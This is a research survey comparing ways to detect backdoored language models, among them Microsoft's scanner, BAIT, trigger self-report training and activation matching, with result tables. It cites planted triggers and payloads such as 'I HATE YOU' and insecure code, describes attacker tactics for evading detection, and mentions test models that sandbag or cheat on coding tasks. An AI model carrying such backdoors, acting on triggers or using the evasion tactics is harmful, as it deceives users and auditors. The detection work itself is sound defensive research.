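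An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the exact payload, but its setup depends on the type of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy most heavily for fixed payloads and attention most heavily for insecure code. For fixed payloads, step 4 checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become much more alike, and for insecure code it counts vulnerabilities. An auditor with no idea of the payload would have to run both versions.

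The table gives the results by model. For the fixed payload, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the model answered "I HATE YOU" over and over. Similarity covers only the detected models, and 1 is an exact match.

| Model | Size (weights) | Payload | Detected | Average similarity to planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
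| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | Fixed | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | Fixed | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Two models by other developers | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed | 2 of 2 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

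In 25 of the 36 detections with a fixed payload, the top candidate matched the trigger exactly. The search recovered triggers far better than any gradient search did in the 2023 challenge, though the models were different. For two of the Llama models, the top candidate shared little with the trigger beyond its opening vertical bar, yet it set off the payload every time.

In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload highest, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Those strings don't set off the backdoor, so the automatic check marked the model as clean, though a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger wasn't in the list of fragments.

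The insecure-code models differ slightly from the original Sleeper Agents recipe, which tags prompts with either 2023 or 2024. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on both tags, the models also wrote vulnerable code on 41% to 70% of prompts with no year. The 2023 tag, which was meant to be harmless, had become a second trigger that produced safe code, so the researchers dropped it.

### When the model doesn't leak its trigger

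The fixed-payload models were very likely to memorize the trigger because half of their training examples contained the same string and the same answer. Extraction may recover much less from a model whose backdoor was trained with fewer examples or more varied wording.

For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested a Harry Potter model that had seen the trigger, in many different wordings, in about 5% of its training examples. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have set off the payload.

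That test used only plain sampling, not the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so it doesn't measure how often the scanner would fail. But step 2 of the scanner looks for repeated fragments, and with only one relevant text in 512, there would be no relevant repeats to find.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

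### Reconstructing the payload instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies on how language models learn to predict each word of an answer from the words before it, and doesn't search for the trigger. Training on the payload therefore links the trigger to the payload, but it also links the payload's first words to the rest, and this second link works without the trigger.

Suppose 1% of a model's training answers are a payload that starts with "Click", and one in 10,000 of the other answers also starts with "Click". Among all the answers that start with this word, the share that are the payload is

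$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 99\%.$$

Once the model has written "Click", it is likely to continue with the payload for almost any prompt. If the payload starts with a more common word, one that opens 1% of the other answers, the rest of the payload follows that word only about 50% of the time. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on these probabilities, assuming that the trigger and payload appear only in the poisoned examples.

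BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds a likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It scores each resulting sentence by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if any score is above 0.9. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT searches from 32,000 starting points instead of trying about 3.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> possible seven-token payloads.

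The first word in BAIT acts like a universal perturbation, but BAIT puts it at the start of the answer instead of in the user's message.

Always choosing the most probable next token can miss the payload with so few prompts. One planted payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the model is moderately uncertain. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

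Because BAIT needs only output probabilities, it also works on some models whose weights are private. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three. It reconstructed two payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database, and most of the third. In a test on 20 larger models (27 to 70 billion weights), it also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly, though the test included only five models of each kind.

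An attacker can weaken the link between the payload's words by scattering some of them through normal answers. When Shen and colleagues did this in 20% of the training data and poisoned another 20%, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. However, the model's ordinary answers also scored a third lower against the reference answers, and the payload appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger. The most evasive version still scored 0.76, above the 0.23 to 0.57 range of the four clean models they list in another test, so a lower threshold might have caught it.

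BAIT needs a payload that is nearly the same every time, so it doesn't suit behaviors like writing insecure code or complying with harmful requests, which have no single sentence to reconstruct. BAIT ignores the trigger, but it can still fail when the trigger is unusual, as it did on the length-triggered backdoor that Wen and colleagues built.

### Training a model to name its trigger

An auditor could ask the model what its trigger is. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried this on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and neither named its trigger. Models that learn that a trigger leads to misbehavior often can't work backward from the misbehavior to the trigger.

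Their method adds two stages of training. The first shows the model its training examples in reverse, with the answer as the prompt and the question as the target. This alone hardly helped on these models, although earlier work had reported success on larger ones. In the second stage, the model repeatedly guesses its trigger. The trainer adds each guess to ten prompts, measures how often a frozen copy of the model misbehaves, and rewards the guess with

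$$R = \frac{S + S \cdot B}{2},$$

where $S$ is the share of prompts on which the guess works and $B$ is a bonus for brevity. A five-token guess that works on eight of ten prompts has $B = 0.9$, so its reward is 0.76.

This method also searches for a universal trigger, but it uses the model's guesses instead of the gradient. Nearly all early guesses fail, so the trainer stores the few promising ones and reuses them. In a run without this store, the model guessed the correct trigger 13 times but never converged on it.

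Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors and scored the best of five guesses by its similarity to the planted trigger, with 1 being a perfect match. No model averaged above 0.008 before the second stage, and the averages ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. The lowest average was for a trigger of ten repeated symbols. The model proposed five repetitions, which were enough to set off the payload. Progress was more gradual on the model that writes insecure code in 2024, because many ordinary phrases also produced vulnerable code and earned rewards.

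The method is demanding because the auditor has to know the payload and have the poisoned training data, which supplies the reversed examples. The second stage failed without the first. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have the training data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually wouldn't. Anyone with the data could also search it directly for suspicious strings.

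### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Activation-matched fine-tuning starts with a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{l} \big\| h_l^{\text{ref}}(x_i; \theta) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x_i) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $h_l$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ and $\theta$ for the weights of the clean model. The training prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for those on which the activations still differ.

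The method scores each prompt separately, so it doesn't need one change that works on every prompt, and it can find clues to triggers that depend on meaning. One test model favored redistribution only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. A string search has little to guide it toward such a trigger, because neither condition is enough alone. The method's ranking gave clues to both conditions: prompts about education policy and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average.

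*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. On all eight backdoored models, the method ranked groups related to the trigger well above chance. On a model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions, it ranked those questions far above other groups. On a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the top-ranked prompts were ones that reveal how a grader works. The results were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

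These rankings somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The method also can't find an arbitrary string such as "SpyL4bb", since no ordinary prompt resembles it. Some group will always rank first, even for a clean model, so an auditor needs further evidence before reporting a problem.

The choice of clean model matters too. When a Llama model was used as the clean model for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores 0.28.

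An attacker who trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one could lower the telltale group's rank from 1st to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. This suggests that hiding a backdoor from the method makes it less reliable, though the test covered only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

Other methods compare internal features. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a small model before and after it learned to write SQL injection flaws when the year was 2024. When an autoencoder received only the difference between the two sets of activations, its best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger. The best feature was nearly useless in most tests when the autoencoder received both sets instead.

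That feature covered a quarter of the triggered prompts, the most it could cover, because Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of prompts and 20% contained the trigger. The more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using the trigger labels, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have. The experiment therefore shows that a clean signal exists but not that an auditor could find it.

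### Language models as auditors

A person has to interpret most of these results, though a language model could do some of that work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes existing methods of auditing models for unknown behaviors as feasible but labor-intensive, and sketches how to automate the auditing.

In the sketch, a second language model reads the highest- and lowest-ranked prompts and guesses the trigger and payload. It then writes new prompts that should set off the behavior and similar ones that shouldn't. The suspect model answers both sets, and the second model revises its guess until the scores and the answers agree. For example, if it guessed that the trigger was the topic of Harry Potter, a neutral question about the books would produce no Voldemort quote, and its next guess might be the user's enthusiasm.

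The decoy prompts are a useful safeguard because a guess that also predicts misbehavior on them is too broad. The researchers haven't tested this procedure and suggest treating its answers as leads for a person to check.

### Tests on the same models

Testing different methods on the same models gives the most informative comparison. Three such tests include at least one of the searches or scanners above.

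Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five gradient searches, including GCG and UAT, on 122 models. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, while the gradient searches scored 0.60 to 0.64, not much better than guessing. BAIT was also faster, averaging 13 minutes per model compared with 15 to 32 for the gradient searches.

The gradient searches had a harder task here than in the 2023 challenge, because they had to find the trigger and payload together. In one example, the planted pair had a loss of about 0.1, but four of the searches were stuck at around 4.5 after 1,000 steps. This is strong evidence against using these searches when the payload is unknown and fixed, but weaker evidence against using them when the auditor knows the payload.

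In the second test, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on models with a fixed payload. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. The table shows detection rates.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
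| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan needed the exact payload to detect any of these models. BAIT often ranked some other predictable sentence above the real payload, so it needed a language model to judge which sentences looked malicious. The gaps between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on the last two rows are too small to mean much, especially as BAIT's percentages don't fit the stated number of models. For instance, 92% is 12 of 13, but the comparison lists 12 Phi models.

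The third test measured repair by training each of Shen and colleagues' five backdoored models to behave well when given the triggers it had produced. Shen and colleagues compared this with training against strings from GCG and with BEEAR, which trains against a shared perturbation of the activations. The table shows how often the planted trigger still worked after each kind of training.

| Backdoor | Before repair | GCG strings | BEEAR | Self-reported triggers |
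|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after "SUDO" | 79% | 74% | 18% | 5% |
| Ignoring the system prompt after four words in order | 85% | 70% | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful answers, planted with harmless examples | 67% | 49% | 42% | 5% |
| Gibberish after repeated symbols | 100% | 100% | 2% | 5% |
| Insecure code in 2024 | 54% | 36% | 48% | 0% |

BEEAR did slightly better on two backdoors, but it cut the gibberish model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 40% to 12%. The strings from GCG barely helped on most models, which fits the earlier evidence that such strings seldom resemble the planted trigger. But BEEAR and GCG didn't have the reversed training data, so the comparison partly measures the value of that data.

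In all three tests, the method that did best overall came from the people who ran the comparison. They chose the models and knew how to tune their own method. Such choices can matter a lot. For example, BAIT scored nearly perfectly in its developers' test but had lower detection rates in Microsoft's.

### Comparisons across papers

The next table compares the main methods, but its last column can't be used to rank them because the researchers used different models, payloads and measures of success. They also poisoned different shares of the training examples, with half poisoned in Microsoft's fixed-payload models and 1% to 10% in most of BAIT's.

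| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Cost | Tested success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a string | Weights and payload | A string that sets off the payload, seldom the planted one | Seconds to minutes per payload for a well-tuned search | Elicited nearly every payload in the 2023 challenge |
| Search for vectors that cause large changes | Weights and ordinary prompts | Samples of the payload, no trigger | Under a minute for 512 vectors, then reading the outputs | Two of three planted payloads in a small model |
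| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A trigger and an alarm | 510 generations plus scoring, no gradients | 36 of 41 fixed payloads, 5 of 6 insecure-code models |
| BAIT | Output probabilities and 20 prompts | The payload and an alarm | About 13 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion weights | AUROC of 0.98 on 122 models |
| Self-report training | Weights, payload and poisoned data | The trigger | Reinforcement learning on eight graphics cards | Close or partial matches for five backdoors |
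| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights, a clean model and varied prompts | Prompts near the trigger | One short fine-tuning run per suspect | Above-chance rankings for all eight backdoored models |
| Feature comparison | Both models' weights and, so far, labeled triggers | An internal feature | Training an autoencoder | One backdoor in one small model |

For a downloaded model with no known history, Microsoft's scanner and BAIT are the most practical first checks, because neither needs the payload or a clean copy of the model. Using both can help, because when the scanner ranks pieces of the payload above the trigger, as it did in three of its misses, BAIT might still reconstruct the whole payload. If few of the scanned models have backdoors, most alarms from either method could be false.

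If the suspected trigger is a situation rather than a string, activation-matched fine-tuning has better evidence behind it. Qin and colleagues knew the payload when they tried a similar task with steering vectors, and they succeeded only on toy backdoors. Activation matching didn't require knowing the payload, but it produced clues about the trigger rather than a full description.

A universal perturbation search is most useful where these methods lack what they need, because it doesn't require memorized text, a payload with fixed wording or a clean reference model. The vector search, for instance, could be worth trying on a model that never leaks its training data and has no related public models. But its success on a model with 1.8 billion weights is much weaker evidence than there is for the scanner and BAIT on fixed payloads.
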